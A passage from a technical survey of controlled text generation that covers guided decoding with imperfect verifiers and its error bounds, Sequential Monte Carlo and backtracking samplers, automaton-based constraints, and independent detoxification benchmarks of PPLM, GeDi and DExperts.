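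Greedy decoding can be a poor choice even for someone who cares only about a high score. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example in which each text is 20 binary digits. A text that begins with 1 always scores 1/512. A text that begins with 0 scores 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. If the base model picks each digit uniformly at random, the expected score is 1/512 after a first digit of 1 and 1/1024 after a first digit of 0. Greedy decoding therefore starts with 1 and always scores 1/512. The exact sampling rule starts with 0 a third of the time and then steers the text to a score of 1, so its average score is about 0.33.

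### Tokens that the program throws away

GeDi's filter and FUDGE's pruning both set some token probabilities to zero. If the discarded tokens held a share d of the guided distribution, the remaining probabilities grow by a factor of 1/(1 − d), and the KL divergence of the output distribution from the guided one is ln(1/(1 − d)) nats at that step. The reverse KL divergence is infinite because some texts can no longer occur.

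GeDi's filter keeps at least a fifth of the weighted distribution, which limits this loss to 1.61 nats per token. In the example with "superb", "dull" and "cinematic", the filter keeps only "superb". The loss is practically zero at the first token, because GeDi's exponent of 30 has already given "superb" nearly all the probability. It rises to 0.55 nats at the 20th token and 1.31 at the 100th. So as length normalisation weakens the exponent, the filter accounts for more of the steering.

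FUDGE discards tokens before the guide scores them. The resulting error depends on the discarded tokens' share of the target distribution, which can be much larger than their share of the base model's. Suppose the 200 most probable tokens hold 98 per cent of the base probability but lead to success only one time in a hundred, while the discarded tokens succeed half the time. The discarded tokens then hold 51 per cent of the target distribution, up from 2 per cent of the base. This example is extreme, but a demanding rhyme may come close to it.

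Yang and Klein tested pruning only on topic control, where many different words can express the topic. Doubling the number of candidates from 200 to 400 barely improved topic control, and perplexity showed no trend (48.9, 40.7 and 49.4 for 100, 200 and 400 candidates). After guidance, they sampled from only the ten most probable tokens, which probably removed more of the distribution than the pruning did.

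### Two bounds for an imperfect guide

Now suppose that the settings are right and the guide is wrong. Write ĥ(s) for its score and h(s) for the true success probability. Meng and colleagues assume that the score is within a factor δ of the truth for every prefix, so that ĥ(s)/h(s) always lies between 1/δ and δ. For texts of L tokens, they prove that

KL(target‖output) < (2L + 2) × ln δ

If the guide is also consistent, the bound becomes

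KL(target‖output) < 2 × ln δ

With errors of up to 10 per cent (δ = 1.1) and 1,000 tokens, the first bound is 191 nats and the second is 0.19.

The proof follows the multiplication that made the exact rule work. At each step, the imperfect guide multiplies the base probability of v by ĥ(s, v)/ĥ(s). These products may not sum to one, so the program divides them by their sum, n(s). This n(s) is the average score one token later divided by the score now, which makes it a direct measure of inconsistency. Over the whole text x, the intermediate scores cancel as before, and the ratio of the two distributions is

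target(x)/output(x) = [h(x)/ĥ(x)] × [ĥ(start)/h(start)] × n(s₀) × n(s₁) × … × n(s_{L−1})

Each bracket is less than δ. Each n(s) is less than δ², because the scores one token later can be too high by a factor of δ while the current score is too low by the same factor. Taking logarithms gives 2 ln δ for the brackets and another 2 ln δ for each of the L tokens. (Meng and colleagues print the ratio inside the divergence upside down, but the limits hold in both directions, so their result stands.)

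For a consistent guide, every n(s) equals 1, so only the errors at the two ends remain. Equivalently, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes a consistent guide as the *exact* guide for a slightly different goal. If the guide gives a finished text a score of 0.9 when it should be 1, the sampler produces somewhat too few such texts but adds no further error, however long the text is.

Neither bound covers a common kind of mistake. Once a banned word is in the text, the true success probability is zero, but a network with an ordinary softmax or sigmoid output still returns a positive number, perhaps 0.001. No finite δ can bound the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities. Suppose the guided model gives a total probability of 0.1 per cent at each step to tokens that make success impossible. About 10 per cent of the texts will have failed after 100 tokens, and about 63 per cent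 after 1,000. When a program can recognise such tokens with certainty, it should ban them and use the guide only to reweight the rest.

### A guide that overrates one letter

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example simple enough to calculate the effect of a small, consistent error. The base model writes *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and the attribute is that *c* never occurs. Under the target distribution, each letter is therefore *a* with probability 0.5 and *b* with probability 0.5. The guide correctly identifies whether a text contains *c*. Its only error is that it scores every prefix ending in *a* too high, in this case by 10 per cent.

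At each step, a gets a weight of 1.1, b gets 1 and c gets 0, so the probability of a is 1.1/2.1, or 0.524 instead of 0.5. No output contains a c, so every text has the attribute. But the distribution gets further from the target as the text gets longer. The table also gives the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event and ranges from 0 to 1.

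| Letters | Total variation | KL(target‖output), nats | NADO's bound, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 191 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 11 | 1,906 |

At a distance of 0.55, someone given one text of 1,000 letters, equally likely to come from either distribution, can identify its source 77 per cent of the time by counting the a's. The expected surplus of a's grows in proportion to the text's length, while the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the length, so the surplus eventually exceeds the variation. At 10,000 letters, a text with equal numbers of a and b is about 85,000 times less likely than it should be.

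Whether this matters depends on how the texts are used. A reader of one text would hardly object to 52 per cent a's. But if the choice at each step were between two ways of describing a person, a large collection of guided texts would have a slant that comes from neither the base model nor the attribute.

At 1,000 letters, NADO's bound is nearly 170 times the actual divergence. The bound assumes that the errors at every step combine in the worst possible way, and it grows with ln δ, whereas the divergence that a small error causes is roughly proportional to the square of the error. Under the same assumption, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, gives a limit of (ln δ)²/2 per token. For δ = 1.1 and 1,000 tokens, this is 4.5 nats instead of 191. For a consistent guide, the same argument applies once to the whole text and gives 0.0045 nats at any length. The divergence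 therefore does grow with length for an inconsistent guide, but when the guide's errors are small, it is much lower than NADO's bound.

The example also shows how consistency stops the growth. The guide gives a prefix ending in a 1.1 times its true value, but the average of its scores one letter later is only 1.05 times the true value. Renormalising at the next step discards the earlier excess, so the program favours a again. A consistent guide could not keep doing this. To choose a with probability 0.524, it would have to let the ratio of its score to the true value rise by 4.8 per cent with each a. Starting from a correct score, the ratio would be nearly 1.10 after two a's. A third such rise would exceed the permitted 10 per cent error, so the guide would have to stop favouring a.

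*Implicit* guides are consistent by construction. A developer trains a second language model and defines the guide's factor for each token as that model's probability divided by the base model's. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* offers this consistency as an explanation for earlier findings that implicit guides work better than explicit ones when they steer token by token. However, multiplying the base probability by this factor returns the second model's probability, so the base model no longer affects the output and the second model has to produce good text by itself. The expert pairs in DExperts and proxy tuning avoid this problem because DExperts divides by the anti-expert's probability, and proxy tuning by that of a small untuned model, instead of the base model's. For the same reason, these pairs are generally not consistent for the base model they steer.

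Consistency also doesn't make a guide accurate, as the weaker results of the exactly consistent DiNADO-Hard showed.

### A guide that is one token late

In the second example from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, the base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward is higher for ones, so each digit is 1 with probability 0.73 under the target distribution. For every prefix, the guide returns the true value of the prefix without its last digit, so its values are always one digit late. This error is not random and is not biased towards either digit.

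The program therefore gets the same score for 0 and 1 when it compares them as the next digit. Equal scores cancel in the normalisation, so the output is the base model's, with half zeros and half ones. For 100 digits, KL(target‖output) is 11 nats, even though no score is off by more than a factor of 1.9. The guide has all the relevant information, but its scores reflect a bad digit only when the program is choosing the next one and can no longer change it. A sampler that can go back and delete tokens could use this late information.

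A guide that halves every score has a larger error (a factor of 2) than the late guide, but it does no harm, because an error matters only to the extent that it differs between candidates at the same step. A single limit on the size of the errors, such as δ, is therefore not enough to distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones.

Trained guides can also detect problems too late. The paper describes a task where the value at many positions depends on whether a count is odd or even, which is notoriously hard for neural networks to learn, while later positions reveal the answer. In another test, a small language model completed strings of nested brackets. With one prompt, about half of its guided completions were valid, and the first fatal mistake often came early, at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 tokens. The guide's score did not prevent the mistake, but on average it fell quickly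 in the positions that followed. Something similar could happen with toxicity if a classifier recognises an insult only once the last fragment of the word has been generated.

### Accurate on average

Developers usually measure a guide's average error on a set of samples, whereas NADO's bounds limit the error on every prefix. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that a guide can have a small average error and still fail completely.

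Suppose a base model writes texts of 40 binary digits, with 0 and 1 equally likely at each position. The target distribution contains only texts that begin with 20 zeros, and it gives half of its probability to one of them, in which a secret sequence of 20 digits follows the zeros. The guide is exact for the first 20 digits, but after the zeros it gives every continuation the same low score, regardless of the secret. Its average relative error on the base model's samples is only about one in a million, because the base model begins a text with 20 zeros about once in a million times. Guided sampling always produces the zeros, then chooses the remaining digits uniformly at random. It therefore produces the secret text in about one in a million attempts, rather than in half of them as the target distribution requires.

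The example is artificial, but steering always moves the text towards prefixes that the base model seldom writes. Testing the guide on unguided samples gives the least information about its accuracy on those prefixes, and even less as the attribute gets rarer.

Testing on texts from the target distribution as well doesn't solve the problem, because a guide can score good texts correctly and give bad alternatives the same high scores. The paper constructs a case in which the mean squared error in the logarithm of the value is small on both the base model's texts and the target's, yet no sampler that relies only on the base model and this guide can reproduce the target. A test set therefore needs prefixes that the guide should reject, including ones that differ from good prefixes by a single token.

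Absolute error is misleading for rare attributes. If one text in ten thousand has the attribute, a guide that always returns zero has a mean squared error of only 0.0001 against the yes-or-no labels, even though it gives no guidance. The quality of guidance depends on the error relative to the true success probability. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that a limit on absolute error becomes useful if the limit is small compared with the overall success rate Z and the developer adds a small constant, proportional to Z, to every score. This result applies to the paper's own backtracking sampler, and whether adding the constant also helps ordinary guided decoding is an open question.

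### What a developer can check

The bounds compare the guide with true success probabilities, which nobody knows. One can estimate the true value for a single prefix by having the base model finish the text many times and counting the successes. Getting a standard error of 5 per cent of the true value takes about 930 continuations if the success probability is 0.3, and about 40,000 if it is 0.01. Sampling can therefore reveal a large error, but it cannot establish the δ in NADO's bounds because nobody can do this for every prefix.

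Testing *calibration* takes less computation. A guide is calibrated if 30 per cent of the prefixes it scores at 0.3 lead to a text with the attribute, and likewise for every other score. One continuation per prefix is enough, because the test averages over many prefixes. The test would detect the error in the guide that overrates the letter a, but not the error in the late guide. The late guide's score is the average true value over the possible last digits, so it is perfectly calibrated on the base model's text even though it gives no guidance.

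A consistency test detects the late guide. It compares the score for a prefix with the average score one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The test needs neither labels nor finished texts. It is easy with a guide like NADO's, which scores the whole vocabulary in one run. For a guide like FUDGE's, one can estimate the average by sampling a few dozen next tokens from the base model.

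The test can miss errors, because a guide that returns 0.5 for every prefix is perfectly consistent. Checking its scores on finished texts, where the correct score is 1 or 0, reveals the error. A guide that is right on every finished text and exactly consistent everywhere must be right on every prefix, as one can prove by working backwards from the end. Small inconsistencies can compound, however. If every score is 0.1 per cent lower than the average score one token later, the score at the start of a 1,000-token text is too low by a factor of 2.7.

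For ordinary guided decoding, it can be easier to measure the distance from the target directly than to measure the guide's errors. The developer lets the base model write many drafts and keeps those with the attribute, which are genuine samples from the target distribution. For each accepted text x, the program computes its probability under the base model, p(x), and under the guided model, q(x). Then

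KL(target‖output) = (average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over the accepted texts) + ln(1/Z)

where Z is the share of drafts accepted. In the example with A and B, strength 2 gives −1.03 + 1.20, or about 0.18 nats, as in the table. This automatically includes the effects of the exponent and the guide's errors. If the program discards tokens, q(x) is zero for some accepted texts, and the developer can report how many of them the guided model could never have written.

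Yang and Klein measured success, fluency and variety, with variety scored as the share of distinct words. On the topic task, that share was 0.35 for the base model, 0.34 for FUDGE and 0.16 for simple weighted decoding. The measure therefore clearly shows a collapse into repetition, but it would not detect a slight tilt like the one in the example with a and b.

Comparing a summary statistic of guided texts with the same statistic for accepted drafts can reveal a skew in the distribution. In the bracket task, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* compares where opening brackets occur in guided texts and in 10,000 accepted drafts. Every guided text was valid because the program checked each string at its final token, but the bracket positions still differed for all 12 prompts. The errors ranged from 0.24 to 0.54, where zero means identical histograms.

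All comparisons of this kind depend on accepted drafts. If an attribute occurs once in ten thousand texts, collecting a thousand accepted drafts takes about ten million attempts, so the check is least practical for rare attributes, where a guide is most useful.

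## Correcting the output with reranking, resampling and backtracking

If a program can check finished texts, it can sample from the target distribution without a guide by rejection sampling, keeping only drafts that pass. If the check gives a probability instead of a yes or no, the program accepts each draft with that probability. The expected number of drafts per accepted text is 1/Z, where Z is the base model's success rate. Reranking instead generates a fixed number of drafts and keeps the best, which helped PPLM mainly where the base model often succeeded unaided. Ten drafts will all lack the attribute 35 per cent of the time if one text in ten has it, and nearly always if only one in ten thousand does.

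*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows how much computation a perfect guide would save. Suppose a text consists of 32 binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and all of them must be 1. On average, rejection sampling needs about 4.3 billion drafts, while a program that accepts or rejects one digit at a time, using exact success probabilities, needs about 64 tries. An imperfect guide's errors can add up over the text, but extra computation can correct for much of this.

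### Weights that correct a greedy choice

In the earlier example with A and B, banning the final tokens that violate the attribute left the first-token probabilities at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The base model puts a tenth of its probability on acceptable endings after A and six tenths after B. Weighting each finished text by that share gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for A and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for B. Dividing each by their total, 0.3, restores the correct probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8.

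The same correction works for any mask. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show that masking gives a valid text the probability

p(x) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

where αₜ is the share of the base model's probability that the mask permits at step t. Masking therefore favours texts that repeatedly forced the base model into unlikely tokens. Weighting each text by the product of the α's cancels the distortion. This is importance sampling, which NADO used to train its guide. The distribution that supplies the drafts, here the masked one, is called the *proposal*.

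Reddy and colleagues instead let the model write an unconstrained draft first, then write the constrained answer with the draft in view. The draft makes the required format more probable, which raises the α's. On school mathematics problems with answers in a fixed format, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent. The method reduces the distortion, but adding the draft changes the prompt, so the output doesn't follow the original target distribution.

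Importance sampling needs many drafts if the proposal is far from the target. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, note that the number of drafts needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the proposal. In the A and B example, this divergence is 0.33 nats. A text with a hundred independent choices of this kind would have a divergence of 33 nats, so importance sampling would need over a hundred trillion drafts.

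### Sequential Monte Carlo, step by step

*Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) applies the weights while the texts are still unfinished, so the program can stop working on poor ones early. It keeps N partial texts, usually called *particles*, and repeats three steps:

1. **Extend.** The program adds a token v to each partial text s, drawn from a proposal q. The proposal can be the base model, a masked version of it, or a guided one.
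2. **Reweight.** It multiplies the text's weight by

   [p(v | s) / q(v | s)] × [ĥ(s, v) / ĥ(s)]

   where ĥ is the guide's score. At the last token, the true score of the finished text replaces ĥ(s, v).
3. **Resample.** It draws N texts from the current N in proportion to their weights, allowing repeats, and makes the weights equal again. Promising texts get copied and poor ones tend to disappear.

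Once all the texts are finished, the program picks one in proportion to the final weights.

Suppose ten texts are sampled from the base model, six starting with A and four with B, and the guide gives them the correct scores of 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B. The A's then have a total weight of 0.6 and the B's 2.4, so resampling ten texts gives two A's and eight B's on average, which are the correct proportions. Without a guide, a mask on the final tokens separates the A's from the B's only at the end, when it is too late to redirect the computation.

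Resampling also loses variety, because copies share the same opening. Loula and colleagues therefore resample only when the weights become very uneven. They measure this with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it is 6 out of 10, which is above their suggested threshold of a third, so they would not resample yet.

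*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applied SMC to constraints such as allowing no word longer than five letters. With masking alone, the model continued "The Fed says" with "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and got stuck, because "mortg" was within the limit but the full word was too long. With SMC, it produced complete sentences, including one that began "it will buy $100B in debt per month". The program also saves computation by storing the base model's activations for openings that several partial texts share.

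Like *beam search*, the method keeps several partial texts, but beam search looks for the single most probable text. Lew and colleagues found that a thorough search completed the same prompt with just "no". A very short text can be the most probable one because long continuations, though more likely as a group, divide their probability among a huge number of specific texts.

### Learning the scores

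In SMC, researchers call the guide's score for a partial text a *twist function*. The ideal twist is the success probability from the exact rule, so a FUDGE guide is already a twist function, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as one.

When SMC uses the guided distribution as its proposal, the weight at each step before the last simplifies to n(s), the measure of inconsistency from the previous section. This is the average score one token later divided by the current score. Ordinary guided decoding divides by n(s) and then discards it, while SMC keeps it as a weight. If the guide overrates every prefix ending in the letter *a* by 10 per cent, then at the next step a text ending in *a* gets a weight of 0.955 and a text ending in *b* gets 1.05. The second weight is 1.1 times the first, which exactly offsets the surplus of *a*'s. With a consistent guide, every n(s) is 1, so resampling has nothing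 to correct until the final check.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they steered a 33-million-parameter story model towards toxic text to find rare bad behaviour. Toxic stories were so rare that rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of samples. When the base model was the proposal, importance sampling usually found no toxic stories, while SMC with a trained twist eventually came close to the target. Both methods came close with far fewer samples when the guided distribution was the proposal, and resampling then neither helped nor hurt.

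They also introduced *contrastive twist learning*, a way to train the guide. It raises the scores of prefixes taken from target texts and lowers the scores of prefixes that the current guide gives high weight to. The two changes cancel once the guided prefixes match those of the target texts. When exact target texts are too rare to collect, the method approximates them using the current guide and importance weights.

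The table gives the KL divergence of the target from the output, in nats, for a single guided text without resampling. The review task used a 345-million-parameter GPT-2. In the infilling task, the model had to write 15 tokens that lead into a given continuation. DPG trains a model to produce the target distribution directly.

| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
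| FUDGE | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| Contrastive | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| DPG | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |

FUDGE's training objective has the right ideal solution, but in these experiments FUDGE came less close to it than contrastive training did. A likely reason is that FUDGE learns from yes-or-no outcomes, which give little information about rare successes. The models were small, so the gaps may differ in size for larger models.

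SMC can also be used to check its own accuracy. Multiplying the average weights from each step gives an estimate of Z, and the average logarithm of this estimate is a lower bound on ln Z. Zhao and colleagues derive an upper bound by including one exact sample from the target among the partial texts. If the two bounds are 0.1 nats apart, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the output and the target cannot exceed 0.1 nats. A developer with even one exact sample can therefore test a sampler for an attribute that is too rare to collect thousands of accepted drafts.

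### How many partial texts are enough

SMC's estimate of Z is correct on average for any number of partial texts. The text it returns is different: its distribution generally reaches the target only in the limit of infinitely many partial texts. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound for finite numbers. For texts of L tokens and N partial texts, with the base model as the proposal, the total variation distance from the target is at most

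√( L² × C × (D + 1) / N )

Here C is the largest factor by which the exact rule raises a token's probability, and D measures the guide's error. With 100 tokens, C = 2 and a perfect guide, the bound requires two million partial texts to guarantee a distance of 0.1. The real error may be much smaller, but the bound guarantees little for the ten or so partial texts people use in practice.

Golowich and colleagues also prove that, even with a perfect guide, this form of SMC can need a number of partial texts proportional to √L. With the same guide, ordinary guided decoding would be exact with one partial text. The random choices in resampling add errors. A variant that accepts or rejects each new token before keeping it avoids this problem.

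SMC can be useful even with a small number of partial texts. Loula and colleagues tested it with ten on each of four tasks. In three of the tasks, a grammar restricted the tokens. Slower checks, such as running a partial program to see whether it crashed, supplied further weights. The scores measure accuracy, except in the molecule task, where they measure similarity to drugs.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data science code | Database queries |
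|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Grammar mask only | 0.09 | 0.19 | not used | 0.56 |
| Weights and checks, no resampling | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Full SMC | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

Resampling helped on every task except database queries. On three of the four tasks, full SMC did at least as well as the version without resampling while using a tenth as many texts. The extra checks contributed more than correcting the mask's distortion, which means that much of the improvement came from information the base model didn't have. In the coding task, the program ran partial code on the test cases that later decided the score, though only to look for errors.

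Other researchers have extended the method. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* uses Loula and colleagues' software to control the grammar in a chatbot's replies, and *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) combines several language models. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses no trained guide. To judge a partial text, it has the base model continue the text several times and averages the results. It does this only when trying to replace low-scoring duplicates, because it takes a lot of computation. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 87.8 per cent of the HumanEval programming tasks and 78.4 per cent of the MATH500 problems, more than the same model achieved with reinforcement learning. The replacement step targets a slightly different distribution from the main sampler, so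 the separate guarantees for the two don't apply to the combination.

Getting closer to the target distribution does not always produce better answers. Golowich and colleagues found that SMC with 32 partial texts beat the best of 32 drafts on most MATH500 problems, but guides whose estimates were further from the true success probabilities often led to higher accuracy. A user who wants one correct answer may therefore benefit from SMC for reasons the sampling theory doesn't explain.

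### Going back: VGB

SMC can drop a bad partial text only if it has a better one to copy. VGB, the algorithm introduced in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, works on a single text and can delete its last token. At each step it stays where it is with probability 1/2, which the proof needs for technical reasons. Otherwise it moves from the current prefix s in one of two ways, chosen in proportion to these weights:

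- add the token v, with weight p(v | s) × ĥ(s, v)
- delete the last token, with weight ĥ(s)

The method cannot delete a token from an empty text or add one to a full-length text. Its forward weights are the same as in guided decoding, so the only real change is the option to delete tokens.

The deletion rule makes the final distribution exact even if the guide misjudges unfinished prefixes. All possible prefixes form a tree, in which the link between a prefix and its one-token extension has a weight equal to the extension's base probability times its score. VGB moves through this tree at random, choosing among the links at each prefix in proportion to their weights. In the long run, it visits each point in proportion to the total weight of the links that meet there. A finished text x has only one link, with weight p(x) × ĥ(x). If the program can check finished texts, ĥ(x) is the true score,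 so VGB visits finished texts in exactly the target's proportions. Errors at earlier prefixes affect only how long it takes to reach those proportions.

When VGB moves, it deletes with probability 1/(1 + n(s)), where n(s) is defined as before, so a fall in the score makes deletion more likely. With the earlier guide that is always one token late, VGB uses the late information to undo the worse digit more often, deleting on 65 per cent of its moves after a 0 and on 41 per cent after a 1.

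With a consistent guide, n(s) is 1 and half of all moves are deletions. The text then grows and shrinks at random, and such a walk needs about L² moves to reach length L. The main theorem reflects this cost. It assumes that finished texts have exact scores and that every earlier score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. After a number of steps proportional to

L² × (1 + ε)⁴ × ln(1/δ)

apart from further logarithmic factors, the finished texts are within a total variation distance δ of the target. The walk may end on an unfinished text, though, and has at least a 1 in 8(1 + ε)L chance of ending on a finished one. Repeating it until it does brings the total to about L³ steps, which a modification that makes the walk linger on finished texts reduces to about L². For 1,000 tokens, that still means on the order of a million steps instead of 1,000, and they have to happen one after another.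 SMC can extend its partial texts in parallel.

A second theorem drops the exact final check and requires only that the ratio of the guide's scores to the true values, and the inverse of that ratio, are both moderate on average over the target's prefixes. Its guarantee is much weaker. Except for texts that together hold a share δ of the target's probability, no text is generated more than 48L(1 + ε)²/δ times too rarely. With 100 tokens, δ = 0.1 and no error, a text could still be generated 48,000 times too rarely. The number of steps grows with L⁵, which shows that it doesn't have to grow exponentially, but the guarantee is far from practical.

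The experiments used a faster version that stops at the first finished text, a shortcut that can bias the output and that the theorems don't cover. In the bracket task, a small model trained mainly on square brackets had to complete strings that opened with 16 tokens of round ones. The alternative was to select among blocks of tokens, with up to 32 candidates per block, but no setting tested beat VGB in both accuracy and variety. On 12 prompts, VGB also matched the bracket positions in accepted drafts better than ordinary guidance did once the guide had some training, and it needed fewer calls to the base model than rejection sampling.

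In the Python task, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. VGB and ordinary guidance could both check the finished test case, so the comparison concerned only the distribution of correct ones. VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for ordinary guidance, a gap of about two standard errors. The two methods were about equal in the types of object they used and in the share of distinct test cases, which was 37 per cent for both. For most tasks, the improvements required more computation.

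### Calculating the future with a simpler model

A third approach avoids sampling possible continuations by replacing the base model with a *surrogate* model simple enough to calculate success probabilities exactly. GeLaTo did this for keywords with a hidden Markov model. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how GeLaTo's successor, Ctrl-G, handles any requirement that a *finite automaton* can check. The automaton reads tokens from left to right and keeps track of a limited number of states, such as whether the word "trophy" has occurred.

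A hidden Markov model also has a limited number of states. At each step it moves from one hidden state to another with fixed probabilities and emits a token with probabilities that depend on the state. Ctrl-G trains one to imitate the base model, pairs its states with the automaton's, and calculates the probability of success for each pair, working backwards from the end of the text. With no tokens left, this probability is 1 if the automaton accepts the text and 0 if it doesn't. With one token left, it is the average over the possible next states, and the same step repeats back to the beginning. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the text's length and the automaton's size, and with the square of the number of hidden states.

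Suppose "trophy" must occur in the next 50 tokens. One hidden state, roughly corresponding to sport, emits the word 2 per cent of the time, and another emits it 0.05 per cent of the time. If the state didn't change, the chance of success would be 64 per cent from the sport state and 2.5 per cent from the other. Ctrl-G multiplies the base model's probabilities by these values, so it steers towards sport long before the word has to appear.

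The surrogate gives a score of zero to any token after which success is impossible, so every finished text meets the requirement. Its other scores are exact for the hidden Markov model but only approximate for the base model, so the output follows the target distribution only as closely as the surrogate matches the base model.

Meta-Ctrl applies this to plans for household robots. A plan must have valid syntax, and its actions must come in an order that makes sense. For example, the robot has to open the dishwasher before it puts a plate inside. A single automaton for both requirements would have 350 million states in a typical task and need 107 terabytes of memory. Yidou-Weng and colleagues use one automaton for tokens and another for whole actions, which reduces the memory to 1.6 gigabytes.

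On 100 household tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 completed none by itself, and only one of its plans ran to the end. Enforcing the syntax alone changed neither number. With both levels enforced, every plan ran and 47 achieved the goal. But the guarantee covers only what the developers encoded. On the BEHAVIOR benchmark, 90 per cent of the plans by the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss ran with Meta-Ctrl, up from 51 per cent without it, but the share that achieved the goal stayed at 40 per cent.

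A surrogate can also learn the base model's errors. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained theirs on the base models' unconstrained plans, which often omit necessary actions. If these plans rarely include opening the dishwasher, a surrogate that imitates them well will give a low score to any prefix that still depends on that action. When every acceptable plan includes the action, the low scores largely cancel, and the automaton ensures that the robot performs it. But if the encoded goal allows another way to finish, guidance will favour the alternative, even where a competent planner would open the dishwasher. Training the surrogate on correct plans would raise the score, but the surrogate would then predict better plans than the base model produces.

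## Independent tests: detoxification, side effects and current models

Most of the results so far come from the teams that developed the methods. Other researchers have tested guides mainly on detoxification, usually with the same collection of prompts and the same automatic scorer. Guides made toxic text less common in most of these tests, but by widely varying amounts. Some tests also revealed harms that the developers had not looked for.

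### The prompts and the scorer

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts* from 100,000 sentences on web pages linked from Reddit, 25,000 from each of four levels of toxicity. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt, which a language model continues for up to 20 tokens. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic.

Toxicity here means a score from Perspective API, an online service from Jigsaw. The score estimates the probability that a text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective API was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, so it is less reliable on text from a language model. When Gehman and colleagues rated 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, their ratings correlated with the scores at 0.65, compared with 0.83 for 100 web documents.

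The usual measure of toxicity is the share of prompts that lead to at least one toxic text (a score of 0.5 or more) in 25 attempts. For the small GPT-2 with non-toxic prompts, this share is 48 per cent. The share of texts that are toxic can be much lower. If all prompts were equally risky, a rate of 2.6 per cent per text would be enough to produce the 48 per cent figure.

### Three results for PPLM

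PPLM was the most effective method that Gehman and colleagues tried. It lowered the share of non-toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic text from 48 to 17 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for further training on non-toxic text and 43 per cent for a ban on a list of swear words and slurs. But the comparison favours PPLM, because the researchers generated only 10 texts per prompt with it, instead of 25, which left fewer chances for a toxic one. They used fewer texts because PPLM took 14 seconds per text, against 0.2 for unguided GPT-2. If the 17 per cent refers to 10 texts, the share for 25 could be as high as 37 per cent.

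Two later tests of PPLM gave quite different results. Liu and colleagues, who developed DExperts, retrained PPLM's classifier for GPT-2 Large and found almost no effect. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tuned PPLM for their own 1.4-billion-parameter model and found a moderate effect. Their study is not fully independent, because Dathathri, the first author of the PPLM paper, co-wrote it. The table shows the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic text.

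| Test | Base model | Texts per prompt with PPLM | Unguided | With PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 10 | 48% | 17% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | 25 | 52% | 52% |
| Welbl and colleagues | Transformer-XL, 1.4 billion parameters | 25 | 44% | 25% |

The tests differ in base model, classifier and settings, and nobody varied these separately, so it is unclear why their results disagree. The step size may have been too small for GPT-2 Large. A good result for PPLM on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another without new tuning.

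Welbl and colleagues also tried reranking with a separate classifier. They generated up to four texts for each prompt, stopped as soon as the classifier rated one safe, and otherwise kept the least toxic. This lowered the share from 44 to 5 per cent for non-toxic prompts and from 87 to 31 per cent for toxic ones, where PPLM lowered it only to 76. Generating four drafts also takes far less computation than PPLM's repeated passes. There is little reason to use the gradient when most drafts are harmless anyway.

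### GeDi and DExperts on GPT-2 Large

Liu and colleagues compared all three methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the same collection and scored toxicity with Perspective API. They ran PPLM on only 1,000 of the prompts because it is slow. They measured perplexity with a larger model, GPT-2 XL, and diversity as the number of distinct three-token sequences in the texts divided by the texts' length.

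| Method | Average worst score in 25 texts | Toxic at least once | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unguided | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

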